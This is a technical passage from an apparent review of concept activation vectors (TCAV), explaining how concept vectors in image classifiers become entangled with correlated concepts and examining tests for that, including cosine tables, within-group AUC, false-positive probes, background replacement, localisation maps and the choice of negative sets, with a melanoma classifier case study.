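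An entangled vector passes this test easily, because the test checks whether the score is repeatable, and a constant bias in the photographs is repeatable too. In the setup of Nicolson and colleagues, all 30 runs use the same positive set and only the random photographs change. If half the necktie photographs show beards, the vector points partly towards beards in every run. Thirty scores of 1, compared with thirty random scores that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, give a t statistic of about 6.8. More runs make the result more significant but don't make the vector more specific to neckties.

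Small differences from 0.5 also become statistically significant when there are many runs. With 500 runs and the same standard deviation, an average score of 0.55 differs from 0.5 with a p value of about 0.005.

A concept can get a significant TCAV score even if it is unrelated to the concept the class depends on. Suppose half of all people have beards, whether or not they wear a necktie, and the class depends only on beards. The analyst collects 100 necktie photographs, and by chance 55 show a beard. Each run compares these with 100 new photographs, about 50 of which show a beard. The necktie photographs include more beards than the new ones in about 82% of runs, so if nothing else affects the vector, the average TCAV score for neckties is about 0.82. Over 30 runs, that is significantly different from 0.5 at a threshold of 0.01.

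Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Schrouff and colleagues. They trained a small network to classify a bar in a noisy image as vertical or horizontal. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and the network reached 100% accuracy on new images. They then learned a vector from red to green and computed its TCAV scores. Colour had a positive influence in the first two layers and a negative one in the third, and its influence was significant in two of the three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV scores depend only on the signs of the derivatives, so they do not show this difference.

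### Scores that keep the magnitude

Schrouff and colleagues proposed a score that keeps the size of the effect. They average the derivative in the direction of the CAV along a straight line from a baseline, such as the activations for a black image, to the activations for the photograph being explained. They then multiply this average by the distance between the two points in that direction. The product estimates how much of the change in the prediction is due to the change along the CAV. For a whole class, they average these values without reducing them to signs.

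The two kinds of score gave different results for a classifier's "basketball" class. The sign-based TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, jersey, floor and hoop, and high for perceived gender (0.85) and perceived race (0.91). The magnitude-based score ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The researchers note that this does not prove the network is unbiased. For the zebra class, "zigzagged" and "dotted" had sign-based scores of 0.0002 and 0.176, which look like a negative influence, but their magnitude-based scores also overlapped with those from shuffled labels.

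Keeping the magnitude helps most when the tilt is slight. For example, the class that depends only on beards can be scored on a photograph of a man with a beard and no necktie, against a baseline that has neither. In the linear model, the magnitude-based score for "necktie" is the square of the vector's cosine with the beard direction. A gap of 0.4 gives 0.14, compared with 1 for a clean beard vector, and a gap of 0.05 gives only 0.0025. The TCAV score is 1 for both gaps. But a clean vector for a concept that matters a little could also give 0.14, so the analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone. Schrouff and colleagues say that confounding in the examples remains a limitation whichever score is used.

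In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) address a related weakness. When a concept has no real influence, the derivative is close to zero, and small errors in the CAV flip its sign. Adding examples makes the CAV more stable but not the sign, because a value centred on zero is equally likely to be positive or negative however narrow its spread. The researchers replace the count of signs with a smooth function that gives about one half for derivatives near zero. In the version they consider most principled, the function divides the derivative by its standard error, so the result is the probability that the concept's true influence is positive.

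That probability accounts only for sampling error. A tilted vector's average derivative is not zero, and the standard error shrinks as the number of examples grows, so more photographs of the same kind make the analyst more certain of the wrong answer. If the false derivative is a tenth of the standard deviation across examples, the score is typically 0.84 with 100 examples and 0.999 with 900.

### Red triangles in the Elements dataset

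Nicolson and colleagues built the Elements dataset to study such errors in networks whose training data they control completely. Each image is 256 pixels wide and shows four objects. A program varies the colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position of each object, and shifts its texture slightly so that, for example, spots do not always fall in the same place. The simple version of the dataset has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). Each combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares", is a class. There are 69 classes, and one image can belong to several.

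They trained the same network, with six convolutional layers, on each of the three versions of the dataset: balanced (every combination is equally likely), one-way (only triangles can be red) and two-way (only triangles can be red, and all triangles are red). To learn a CAV for "red", they generated images in which all four objects were red and compared them with random images from the same version. They averaged the cosine similarities over 30 CAVs per concept.

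The cosine similarity between the red and triangle vectors rose from each version to the next, and the distributions of dot products showed the same trend. In the balanced network, triangle images scored about the same as random images along the red vector, as did red images along the triangle vector. In the other two networks, red images and triangle images both scored higher than random images along both vectors.

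In the one-way version, the positive set for "red" contains only triangles, while the positive set for "triangle" contains all three colours. The red vector should therefore tilt towards triangles more than the triangle vector tilts towards red, but a single cosine cannot show this difference.

#### Why the colours have negative similarities

Nicolson and colleagues rule out superposition as the cause of the negative cosines between the vectors for red, green and blue, since these networks have more neurons than features. They suggest instead that training favours opposed directions for concepts that cannot occur together.

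The choice of examples could produce the same result without any such tendency in the network. Suppose the network represents the three colours along perpendicular directions $c_r$, $c_g$ and $c_b$ of equal length. All objects in the positive set for red are red, while in the random images of the balanced version a third of the objects have each colour. The pattern vector for red is then proportional to

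$$c_r - \tfrac{1}{3}(c_r + c_g + c_b) = \tfrac{1}{3}(2c_r - c_g - c_b) .$$

Its cosine with the corresponding vector for blue is −0.5. With $n$ equally common colours the cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, and noticed that the average similarity within a group roughly followed the number of concepts in it. They used classifier vectors, so the exact values need not match. They doubt photographs would show similar groups, because natural concepts seldom divide into a few exclusive options.

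A negative tilt also distorts the TCAV score. If a class depends only on blue, the derivative along the red vector is negative for every input, so red gets a score of 0. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network treats red as evidence against the class, when the score comes only from the blue component of the red vector.

#### The score for "striped triangles"

The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues expected every other concept to have a low or insignificant score. In the balanced network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the one-way network "red" had a high score too.

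They call this score misleading and attribute it to the association between the red and triangle vectors. They argue that the network does not use red because 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contain striped triangles and the network misclassified none of them. Triangles in the one-way version come in all three colours, so this result shows that the network can recognise a striped triangle with no red in it. Red could still influence the score, because in that version red always implies triangle.

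Two simple networks each add up points for an object and call it a striped triangle if the total exceeds 1.5. Network A gives 1 point for stripes and 1 for a triangle. Network B gives 1 for stripes, 0.8 for a triangle and 0.6 for red.

| Object | Occurs in the one-way version? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green striped triangle | yes | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Red striped triangle | yes | 2.0 | 2.4 |
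| Red solid triangle | yes | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Blue solid triangle | yes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Blue striped square | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Red striped square | no | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Both networks correctly classify every object that the one-way version allows. But red raises the class score in network B, so a high TCAV score for red would be correct there. Network B first makes a mistake on the red striped square, which the dataset excludes. The other 2,626 test images do not reveal this mistake, since an image without a striped triangle cannot contain a striped red object.

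It is unclear which of the two the trained network resembles more. Every red shape in the training data was a triangle, so training did not penalise the network for using red to identify triangles. But the network had to recognise green and blue triangles by their shape anyway.

Comparing red striped squares, circles and pluses with green or blue copies that are identical in every other way would show whether the network uses red as evidence for "striped triangles". If the score for that class is higher for the red copy, it does. The experimenter has to compare scores rather than predicted classes, because a network that gives red only 0.3 points would still classify the red square correctly. Recolouring striped triangles in the same way would show whether red adds to the score when the triangle is already visible, and would use only objects like those in the training data. The balanced network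 could serve as a control for both comparisons. Generating the images would be quick, since Elements takes 0.004 seconds per image.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar check on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and each of the others had a fixed probability of showing a random word instead. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where accuracy stayed high only if a network had learned to use the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it.

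TCAV's results matched the networks' behaviour in this experiment even though caption and picture were perfectly correlated in one of the training sets. One likely reason is that the researchers learned the caption vector from images that kept the caption but had all their other pixels shuffled, so the positive set contained no recognisable cabs or cucumbers.

*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a less favourable result with captions. An AlexNet, an older image classifier, was trained on data in which no picture of a dog had the caption "cat". The directional derivatives of the dog class along the "cat" caption vector were still positive for every sample. *Cause and Effect* treats this as a failure of linear explanations, but a vector that also encodes the presence of any caption could produce the same result. The positive derivatives could also be right because, as with the red squares, the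 absence of a combination from the training data does not show how the network responds to it.

### Overlaps in ImageNet

Nicolson and colleagues repeated the cosine comparison on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 30 CAVs for each concept. The associations were less clear than in Elements, though most made sense. The overlap between "hedge" and "sidewalk" is the most likely to mislead, and it comes from photographs of hedges beside paths and roads. If a class depends on paved ground, a hedge vector that partly encodes paved ground can give hedges a high TCAV score for that class. The comparison does not show how often this happens, because it measures only the similarity between vectors and ImageNet has no known answer for checking such a score.

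Another of their probe datasets shows how easily the problem can arise. Most of their examples came from Broden, a collection of images with labelled textures and objects, but they took the "anemone" photographs from ImageNet's test images of the anemone fish. A vector learned from these may well encode the fish along with the anemone. Its TCAV score for the anemone fish class could then be high even if the network ignored anemones.

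The same doubt applies to findings about people. Kim and colleagues reported that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a standard image classifier. The network may associate aprons with women, or the photographs that defined "female" may have differed from the comparison photographs in clothing or setting. In either case, we would expect a high score that passes the significance test.

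## Tests that reveal entanglement

An entangled vector and a clean one can give the same TCAV score, so an analyst who wants to know whether a "female" vector also encodes clothing has to examine the vector itself. The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal entanglement, because a necktie probe can become more accurate by partly encoding beards. Researchers have tried four other kinds of test. They compare the vectors of many concepts, score one concept's vector on the labels of another, train a second probe on the mistakes of an ordinary one, and alter the photographs or find which part of them the vector responds to.

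### Cosine similarities between many concepts

The most common test uses only the concept vectors, all learned at the same layer, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair. Erogullari and colleagues did this for the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using pattern vectors from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained to recognise blond hair. They compared the table of similarities with a table of the correlations between the labels. Both contain a block of attributes associated with women and a block of attributes associated with men. Vectors for concepts that often appear together, such as "beard" and "mustache", point in similar directions, while vectors for concepts that seldom do, such as "mustache" and "makeup", point in opposite directions.

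The match suggests that much of the overlap comes from co-occurrence, but the numbers in the two tables are not on the same scale. In the necktie example, the co-occurrence gap for beards is $\Delta_{12} = 0.4$. Sorting the same photographs by beard instead gives a gap for neckties, $\Delta_{21}$. Five in six of the photographs with beards show a necktie, compared with five in 14 of the rest, so $\Delta_{21}$ is 0.48. If the network represents the two concepts along perpendicular directions of equal length, the cosine between their pattern vectors is

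$$\cos(p_1, p_2) = \frac{\Delta_{12} + \Delta_{21}}{\sqrt{1 + \Delta_{12}^2}\,\sqrt{1 + \Delta_{21}^2}} = 0.73 ,$$

although the correlation between the labels is only 0.44. The cosine is higher because each vector tilts towards the other. An analyst who took 0.73 as proof that the network merges neckties with beards would be wrong. With directions 60 degrees apart in the network, the same photographs would give 0.90. Only a cosine well above the value that the labels predict points to overlap in the network.

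Noise has the opposite effect and pulls cosines towards zero, so the analyst also needs to know how similar two vectors for the same concept are. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 vectors per concept and average the cosine over all pairs whose random photographs differ. They leave out the other pairs because a shared negative set makes two vectors more similar, whatever their concepts are. The diagonal of the table then shows how similar repeated vectors for one concept are, and the red and triangle vectors in Elements were almost that similar to each other.

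For pattern vectors with independent noise, the correction is simple. If repeated vectors for the two concepts have average cosines $r_1$ and $r_2$ with themselves, then

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \text{noise-free cosine} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2} .$$

An observed cosine of 0.2 between two concepts therefore corresponds to 0.5 without noise if each concept's repeated vectors agree at 0.4. Each repeated vector should come from separate positive photographs and separate negative ones. Nicolson and colleagues reuse the positive set, which makes the agreement $r$ too high and the correction too small.

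Noise can greatly reduce the measured cosine between two concept vectors. With 50 positive and 50 negative photographs, a noise variance of 0.01 in each dimension, and a pattern vector of length one before noise, vectors recomputed for the same concept from new photographs have a cosine of 0.55 in 2,048 dimensions. A noise-free cosine of 0.5 between two concepts is then measured as 0.27. In 100,352 dimensions, it is measured as 0.012. That is almost four times the typical cosine between random directions in that space (0.003), but it could be mistaken for independence.

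A low cosine therefore doesn't prove that a vector is free of other concepts, since most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also point out. In their comparison of probes, the average cosine was a poor guide to robustness. A probe trained to match the outline of the object performed best on changed backgrounds, whether it had separate weights for each grid position or shared weights across positions. Yet the average cosine between its concept vectors was 0.336 in one case, the highest among probes of that type, and 0.055 in the other, the joint lowest.

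An average can also hide a strongly entangled pair. The orthogonality score of Erogullari and colleagues is one minus a concept's average absolute cosine with all the others. If a CelebA attribute had a cosine of 0.9 with one other attribute and 0 with the remaining 38, its score would be 0.977, close to the maximum of 1. The score also doesn't measure whether a vector detects its concept. Forty random directions would score close to 1, so the researchers also track how well each vector separates photographs with and without its concept.

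The table covers only the concepts someone thought to include, but a block of related cosines can suggest a missing one. Among the object vectors of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the most similar pairs were "countertop" and "toilet" (0.535) and "towel" and "toilet" (0.502), while "sky" had a cosine of −0.374 with "toilet" and −0.360 with "countertop". This is probably because all these vectors partly encode whether a photograph was taken indoors. That property had no vector of its own because it is not an object.

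#### Comparing neighbours instead of cosines

In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) rank the other concepts by vector similarity for each concept and list the $t$ nearest. They compare two sets of vectors by the average share of neighbours the lists have in common. If the neighbours of "grey wing" are "grey tail", "grey back" and "grey head" in one set and "grey tail", "grey back" and "black beak" in the other, the overlap for that concept is two thirds.

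They build four scores from this overlap:

- Stability is the overlap between vectors from training runs with different random seeds.
- Robustness is the overlap before and after small changes to the data. They flip 1% of the concept labels and add noise to the images.
- Responsiveness is the loss of overlap after they replace images and labels with random ones, which should be large.
- Faithfulness is the overlap between a concept's nearest vectors and the concepts that have the most similar effects on the predicted labels.

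Classifier vectors had low stability and robustness on CUB, a set of bird photographs with labelled attributes, and on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes. The nearest neighbours in a single cosine matrix may therefore change when someone repeats the experiment, so the exact order of the cosines in one row is weak evidence.

These scores can mislead as a test for entanglement, because Raman and colleagues treat co-occurrence as the ideal. Their reference, the label basis, represents each concept by the list of training examples that contain it, so concepts that occur together are close. In their version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each digit always has its own colour. Classifier vectors paired every digit with the right colour, a perfect result by this standard. But when two concepts always occur together, the examples can't separate them, so the vectors for "2" and its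 colour should be nearly the same, and the perfect result reflects complete entanglement.

### Scoring a vector on another concept's labels

A more direct test uses photographs labelled for two concepts. The analyst computes the score $a \cdot v$ of every photograph along the necktie vector and checks whether the scores separate photographs with beards from photographs without. The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a beard scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. It is 0.5 when the scores carry no information about beards, and 1 when every photograph with a beard scores higher than every one without. Nicolson and colleagues formally define entanglement as this last case.

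Applied to the whole probe dataset, this test fails a perfect vector. Let the necktie vector give every photograph with a necktie a score of 1 and every other photograph 0, whether or not there is a beard. A photograph with a beard has a necktie with probability 0.83, and one without a beard has a necktie with probability 0.36. Counting ties as half, the AUC for beards is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.83 - 0.36}{2} = 0.74 .$$

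The vector ranks beards well above chance only because the photographs with beards contain more neckties.

The solution is to run the test twice, once on photographs that all show a necktie and once on photographs that show none. An unentangled vector then has an AUC of 0.5 in both groups. The table uses the model from the earlier sections, with perpendicular directions and a noise variance of 0.25.

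| Necktie vector | AUC for beards, all photographs | AUC for beards, within each necktie group |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, along $u_1$ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier vector | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Pattern vector | 0.81 | 0.70 |

When there is little noise, even a slight tilt pushes the AUC towards 1, so the AUC does not measure the size of the tilt. It helps to also report the average difference in score that a beard makes within a group, divided by the average difference that a necktie makes. This ratio is 0 for the clean vector, 0.24 for the classifier vector and 0.4 for the pattern vector.

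The groups can become very small. Among 100 test photographs without a necktie, only 10 show a beard. An AUC computed from those 10 against the other 90 has a standard error of about 0.10, so a true value of 0.63 could easily be measured as 0.5. If neckties and beards always occur together, one of the two groups is empty and the test is impossible.

Splitting by necktie also leaves other differences between people with and without beards. All the people with beards are men, while those without include women, so a necktie vector that responds to men will appear to respond to beards. The analyst can split by gender too, which makes the groups even smaller, or use a statistical test that holds several labels fixed at once. Rane and colleagues use such a conditional test to check whether a network's predictions depend on a concept after accounting for the other labelled concepts.

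Nicolson and colleagues' comparison of scores on Elements has the same weakness. In the version where only triangles can be red, images full of triangles scored higher along the red vector than random images did. But triangle images contain more red. If the nine permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common, a third of the triangles are red, compared with a ninth of all objects, so even a vector that encoded only red would score triangle images higher. Comparing green or blue triangles with green or blue squares would show entanglement, and the program that draws the images could easily supply them.

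#### Concepts in sentences

In their language-model experiments, Mueller and colleagues scored each probe on the labels of every concept. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. They introduced the correlations between concepts by oversampling the training sentences, so those correlations could not inflate the scores on test sentences the way neckties inflate the score for beards.

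They applied a related test to the features of sparse autoencoders. They estimated how important each feature was for predicting each concept, then computed a disentanglement score from the spread of these importances. The score is 1 if the feature predicts a single concept and 0 if it predicts all of them equally. With four concepts, a feature with 70% of its importance on one concept and 10% on each of the others scores only 0.32. Most of the autoencoder features scored high, while the models' raw activations did not.

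But when the researchers increased the feature most correlated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, the model's representation of unrelated concepts often changed too.

#### Vectors that pass but mislead

A vector can respond to only one concept even though a step along it changes others. In the necktie model with directions 60 degrees apart and no noise, the classifier vector passes both tests, with an AUC of 0.5 within each group and a cosine of 0 with the beard direction. A step along it adds necktie but also removes some beard, so its TCAV score mixes the two effects. The true necktie direction $u_1$ fails both tests because adding a beard raises a photograph's score along it by half as much as adding a necktie does.

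An analyst has to look at the network's output to see what a step along a vector does. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "dog" in ResNet50, whose 1,000 classes include 117 dog breeds, by computing the dog vector's TCAV score for every class. A step along the vector raised the scores of the dog classes about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed near 50%, as they should if dogs are irrelevant to them. Related classes such as primates had smaller rises, which hints that the vector partly encodes animals in general.

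In several late layers, the dog classes did not stand out. The researchers suspect that the vectors there capture the concept poorly, even though probes usually become more accurate in later layers. The check works for dogs because many classes obviously depend on that concept, but for a concept such as "hedge", nobody knows in advance which classes should respond.

### Vectors learned from false positives

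Cosine tables and scores on other labels can reveal entanglement only with concepts that someone has labelled. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues devised a test that needs no list of candidate concepts. They trained a second probe on the false positives of an ordinary probe, without any examples of the object. The second probe's vector is called the false-positive vector. If the ordinary probe misclassifies 19% of photographs without the object, collecting 50 false positives takes about 260 such photographs.

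The analyst can also look at the classifier's mistakes. Photographs wrongly classified as containing a building tended to show sky. Those wrongly classified as containing a car showed roads and buildings, and those wrongly classified as containing a dog showed other animals.

The second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The margins over chance, 24 and 31 points, don't show that three quarters of an ordinary probe's ability comes from correlated context. To see why, suppose the necktie model has no second concept and its necktie vector is perfectly clean. Apart from whether they show a necktie, photographs then differ along the vector only through noise, the sum of many small and unrelated causes. A probe with 81% accuracy must still sometimes mistake a noisy photograph without a necktie for one with a necktie.

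These mistakes differ systematically from other photographs only in scoring high along the vector. On average they lie 0.81 of the way from the photographs without a necktie to those with one. A second probe trained on enough of them would recover the necktie vector, with a cosine of 1, and would rank photographs by necktie equally well. The result for a perfectly clean vector would look worse than the one the researchers report.

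In practice, 50 photographs cannot determine the direction that precisely, so the cosine would be lower. The mean cosine in the experiment was 0.62. Training two ordinary probes for the same object on separate photographs, then measuring the cosine between them, would show how close two vectors get when both are meant to capture the object. If that cosine were also around 0.62, the false-positive vectors would be as close to the ordinary ones as any vector could be expected to get at this sample size.

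The content of the mistakes is stronger evidence. If noise alone produced them, 50 false positives for "building" would have nothing visible in common, but many of them show sky, which points to a particular second concept. But a shared feature is not always spurious. A probe for dogs that responds to cats has probably learned fur, faces and legs, which dogs also have. The researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the object without being necessary for it. By that definition, fur may be spurious for dogs and roads for cars, though an analyst would worry much more about the roads.

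They also used the second vector to look at what the two vectors share. They subtracted from the ordinary vector its component along the false-positive vector,

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\, v_{\text{fp}} ,$$

and generated images that strongly match the result. For "car", vegetation and pieces of road were prominent in the images for the original vector and much less so after the subtraction. At a cosine of 0.62 the remaining vector has 78% of the original length. The subtraction removes everything the two vectors share, though, and in the noise-only case that would be the concept itself.

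### Changing the background

If a horse probe relies on pasture, it should fail on horses at the beach. Photographs of horses on beaches are rare, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made their own test images. They used the object outlines that come with their dataset to replace the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the object. They call a probe's accuracy on these images its hard accuracy. The standard classifier vector's accuracy fell from 0.829 on the original photographs to 0.551 on the altered ones, where 0.5 is chance.

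If the fall in accuracy were due only to the lost context, the object itself would account for 0.051 of the 0.329 by which the original accuracy exceeded chance, and context for the other 85%. But the altered images also differ from the network's training images in ways unrelated to context. A cut-out horse has sharp edges, is lit from the wrong side, and may be the wrong size for its surroundings. Even a probe that had learned only horses could lose accuracy on such images.

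The probe trained to match the object's outline is a rough control. Its accuracy fell from 0.633 to 0.590 on the same images, so it kept about two thirds of its margin over chance. If this probe does not use context, and the alterations reduce every probe's margin by the same proportion, the alterations alone would have lowered the standard classifier's accuracy to 0.72. The remaining fall to 0.551, about 60% of the total, would be due to context.

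This estimate is crude. The outline probe probably uses some context itself, which would make the share due to context larger. It is also a poor detector even on ordinary photographs, so its results are weak evidence of how a good detector would perform. No probe in the comparison had an accuracy above 0.607 on the altered images. Either all of them rely heavily on context or the images are hard for any linear probe to classify, and these accuracies are not enough to tell which.

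A better control would use the same cut-and-paste editing without changing the context. The analyst cuts a horse out of a photograph of one pasture and pastes it into a photograph of another, then pastes the same horse onto a beach. The drop in score from the original photograph to the second pasture measures the effect of the editing, and the further drop from the second pasture to the beach measures the reliance on context. A small set of real photographs of horses in unusual places would help check both measurements.

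Replacing the background tests only for entanglement with the background. A red vector that also encodes triangles would pass, because a red triangle is still a red triangle on a new background. The analyst has to change the object itself, for example by recolouring it, to detect this kind of entanglement.

#### Changes along the vector

The same researchers also measure how much a change to a photograph moves its activations along the vector. They subtract the activations after the change from those before to obtain $\Delta z$, and they define robustness as

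$$R = 1 - \text{mean}\left( \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|} \right) .$$

The score is 1 if the change is always perpendicular to the vector and 0 if the change always lies along it. For the standard classifier vector, the scores were 0.989 for flipping the photograph left to right, 0.982 for removing colour, 0.978 for adding noise and 0.938 for replacing the background.

All four numbers are high, but a random vector would score even higher. The fraction in the formula is the absolute cosine between the vector and the change in activations. For a random vector in that layer's 100,352 dimensions, it averages 0.0025, which gives a robustness of 0.997. The cosine is about 25 times as large for new backgrounds (0.062) and about four times as large for left-to-right flips. Background changes therefore move activations along the concept vectors far more than chance would, but some of this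 may be due to the object's new edges rather than the scenery.

### Locating the response in the photograph

A horse vector that responds to grass should get part of its score from the grass. In a convolutional layer this is easy to check, because the activations keep their place in a grid of positions laid over the photograph. The probe's total $a \cdot v + b$ is a sum over all positions and channels, so an analyst can split it by position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues assign to the position in row $i$ and column $j$ the amount

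$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c} v_{cij}\, a_{cij} ,$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The constant $b$ is shared out equally, so the amounts add up to the probe's total. Enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it, they form a localisation map.

For "car", the maps of the classifier vector highlighted wheels and the road below the car. For "building", they often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph. The researchers suspect that the classifier uses this corner to detect sky, and so to tell whether the photograph was taken outdoors. It surprised them that only the corner lit up, since a sky detector should respond to the whole sky. They tentatively suggest that this happens because the network pads the edges of its input, which lets it encode absolute position. Sharing weights across positions made the corner much less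 prominent. None of their other visualisations showed the reliance on the corner as clearly.

Nicolson and colleagues map where a vector is sensitive without using any photographs. At each grid position, they compute the length of the vector's weights across the channels, which they call the spatial norm. A vector for "dark borders" in photographs of skin lesions had most of its weight along the top edge, so it represented a dark top edge more than dark borders in general. When they randomly flipped the photographs in the probe dataset, the probe became more accurate, but the weights remained lopsided. Spatial norms can reveal that a vector is tied to a location, but not that it is tied to another concept, such as a beard, because they don't show what the vector is sensitive to.

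#### The segmentation score

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues score localisation maps by the share of the positive values that falls inside the object's outline. This segmentation score averaged 0.161 for the standard classifier vector, so about a sixth of the evidence for the object came from positions on the object.

The score means little without knowing how large the objects are. If the positive amounts were spread evenly across the photograph, the score would equal the object's share of the area. A score of 0.16 would therefore be good for a dog that fills 2% of a photograph but poor for a building that fills half of it. The researchers included any object that covers at least 1% of the image, so the sizes varied widely. A fair comparison would divide each score by the object's share of the area.

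Position in the grid also corresponds only roughly to position in the photograph. Deep in the network, the activations at each position depend on a large part of the image, so a position over the horse can respond to the grass around it, and the analyst would attribute that response to the horse. Positions beside the horse can likewise respond to its legs. The score also discards negative amounts, so it misses any concept whose presence lowers the total. As with new backgrounds, the test can't detect a second concept that occupies the same place as the first. For example, a map for "red" looks the same whether the vector responds to the colour of a red triangle or to its shape.

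#### Heatmaps in a case with a known answer

Erogullari and colleagues traced the score back to individual pixels using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. On CelebA, where blond hair and neckties seldom occur together, the heatmap for each concept showed negative relevance in the region of the other, meaning that blond hair lowered the necktie score.

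They then created an overlap to see whether the heatmaps would show it. They added a timestamp to some of the celebrity photographs, and a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, the same rates as in the necktie example. The heatmap for the timestamp vector highlighted the white box too. Because they had placed both objects, they could measure the share of relevance that fell on the timestamp. That share was higher for a vector they had trained to be perpendicular to the others.

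#### Synthetic images

An analyst can generate an image that produces a strong response instead of looking for one in existing photographs. A program starts from random pixels and changes them step by step so that the resulting activations match the vector more closely. After each step, it rotates, scales or crops the image slightly, which keeps the image from filling with fine patterns that mean nothing to people. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated such images for several objects, the classifier vector for "boat" produced water along with boats, the one for "car" produced roads, and the one for "horse" produced grass or hay.

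Synthetic images need no second set of labels and can show concepts nobody thought of, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. The researchers cite earlier studies in which synthetic images helped people little more than strongly matching photographs did, and in which networks processed synthetic images differently from natural ones. Grass around a horse in a synthetic image suggests that the vector responds to grass but doesn't show how strongly. An image without grass doesn't rule out a response to it.

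Sorting real photographs by how well they match the vector avoids strange images but makes it hard to separate concepts that appear together. The photographs that best match a "car" vector will mostly show cars on roads, whether the vector responds to the car, the road or both. For this reason, the researchers found sorted photographs less effective at exposing correlated concepts than maps and synthetic images. Sorting only photographs without cars would be more informative, since a car could not be the reason any road scenes ranked highly.

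## Choosing the positive and negative examples

A concept activation vector depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones, so both sets determine which other concepts it encodes. Analysts choose positive photographs that show the concept, but they often fill the negative set with whatever random photographs are at hand.

### What the negative set contrasts with

A skin lesion may have blood vessels in a regular pattern, vessels in an irregular pattern, or no visible vessels. Suppose we measure activations relative to the mean for lesions without vessels. Let $s$ be the average of the means for regular and irregular vessels, and $d$ half the difference between them. The mean for regular vessels is then $s + d$ and the mean for irregular vessels is $s - d$. The vector $s$ represents the presence of vessels, and $d$ represents their regularity. An analyst who wants a vector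 for "regular vessels" could use lesions with irregular vessels, lesions without vessels, or a mix of both as negative examples.

| Negative set | Pattern vector for "regular vessels" |
|---|---|
| Lesions with irregular vessels | $2d$ |
| Half with irregular vessels, half without vessels | $0.5s + 1.5d$ |
| Random lesions (10% regular, 10% irregular, 80% without vessels) | $0.8s + d$ |
| Lesions without vessels | $s + d$ |

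Every row has the same positive set and label, but the first vector encodes only regularity, while the last encodes presence and regularity equally.

For related textures, Kim and colleagues built the negative set from the other concepts instead of random photographs, so the negatives for "striped" were dotted and meshed images. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, similarly takes the negatives for each concept from image regions that show the other concepts. This removes whatever the concepts share, but it also makes their vectors point partly away from each other. If the network represents three textures along perpendicular directions of equal length, the resulting pattern vectors have cosines of −0.5 with one another, as the colour vectors in Elements would.

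Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat a CAV as a random vector whose distribution follows from the distributions of the positive and negative examples. They warn that the CAV can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of negatives, which earlier work had largely overlooked. To illustrate this, they manipulated a CAV in a ResNet-18 so that the TCAV scores of chosen classes moved towards 0 or 1. This is a worst case that honest analysts are unlikely to produce by accident.

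### The melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues show how the negative set can spoil an ordinary analysis. They followed a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues that used CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis. That study's data are not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma on ISIC 2019, an open collection of skin images. The model's validation AUC was 0.91.

The clinical concepts came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts had labelled 12 of them, such as regular and irregular streaks. They marked each kind of feature as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three possible shortcuts themselves: rulers, dark corners left by a circular aperture, and dark rectangular borders. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 vectors for each, using a different random seed each time to select the negative images.

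With random images as negatives, the probes for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers therefore switched to images in which the experts had labelled the feature "absent", and accuracy rose to 60 to 75%. The probes for the three shortcuts reached 80 to 90%, probably because those concepts are simpler.

The TCAV scores looked sensible with either negative set. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular and atypical concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who relied on these scores alone could have reported that the network reasons much as an expert does.

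With the "absent" negatives, the vectors for opposed concepts were often each other's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Nicolson and colleagues had expected these vectors to have negative cosines, or at least to be less similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts. The vector for regular vascular structures had a negative or zero cosine with every concept except irregular vascular structures, with which its cosine was 0.11. The pattern disappeared with random negatives.

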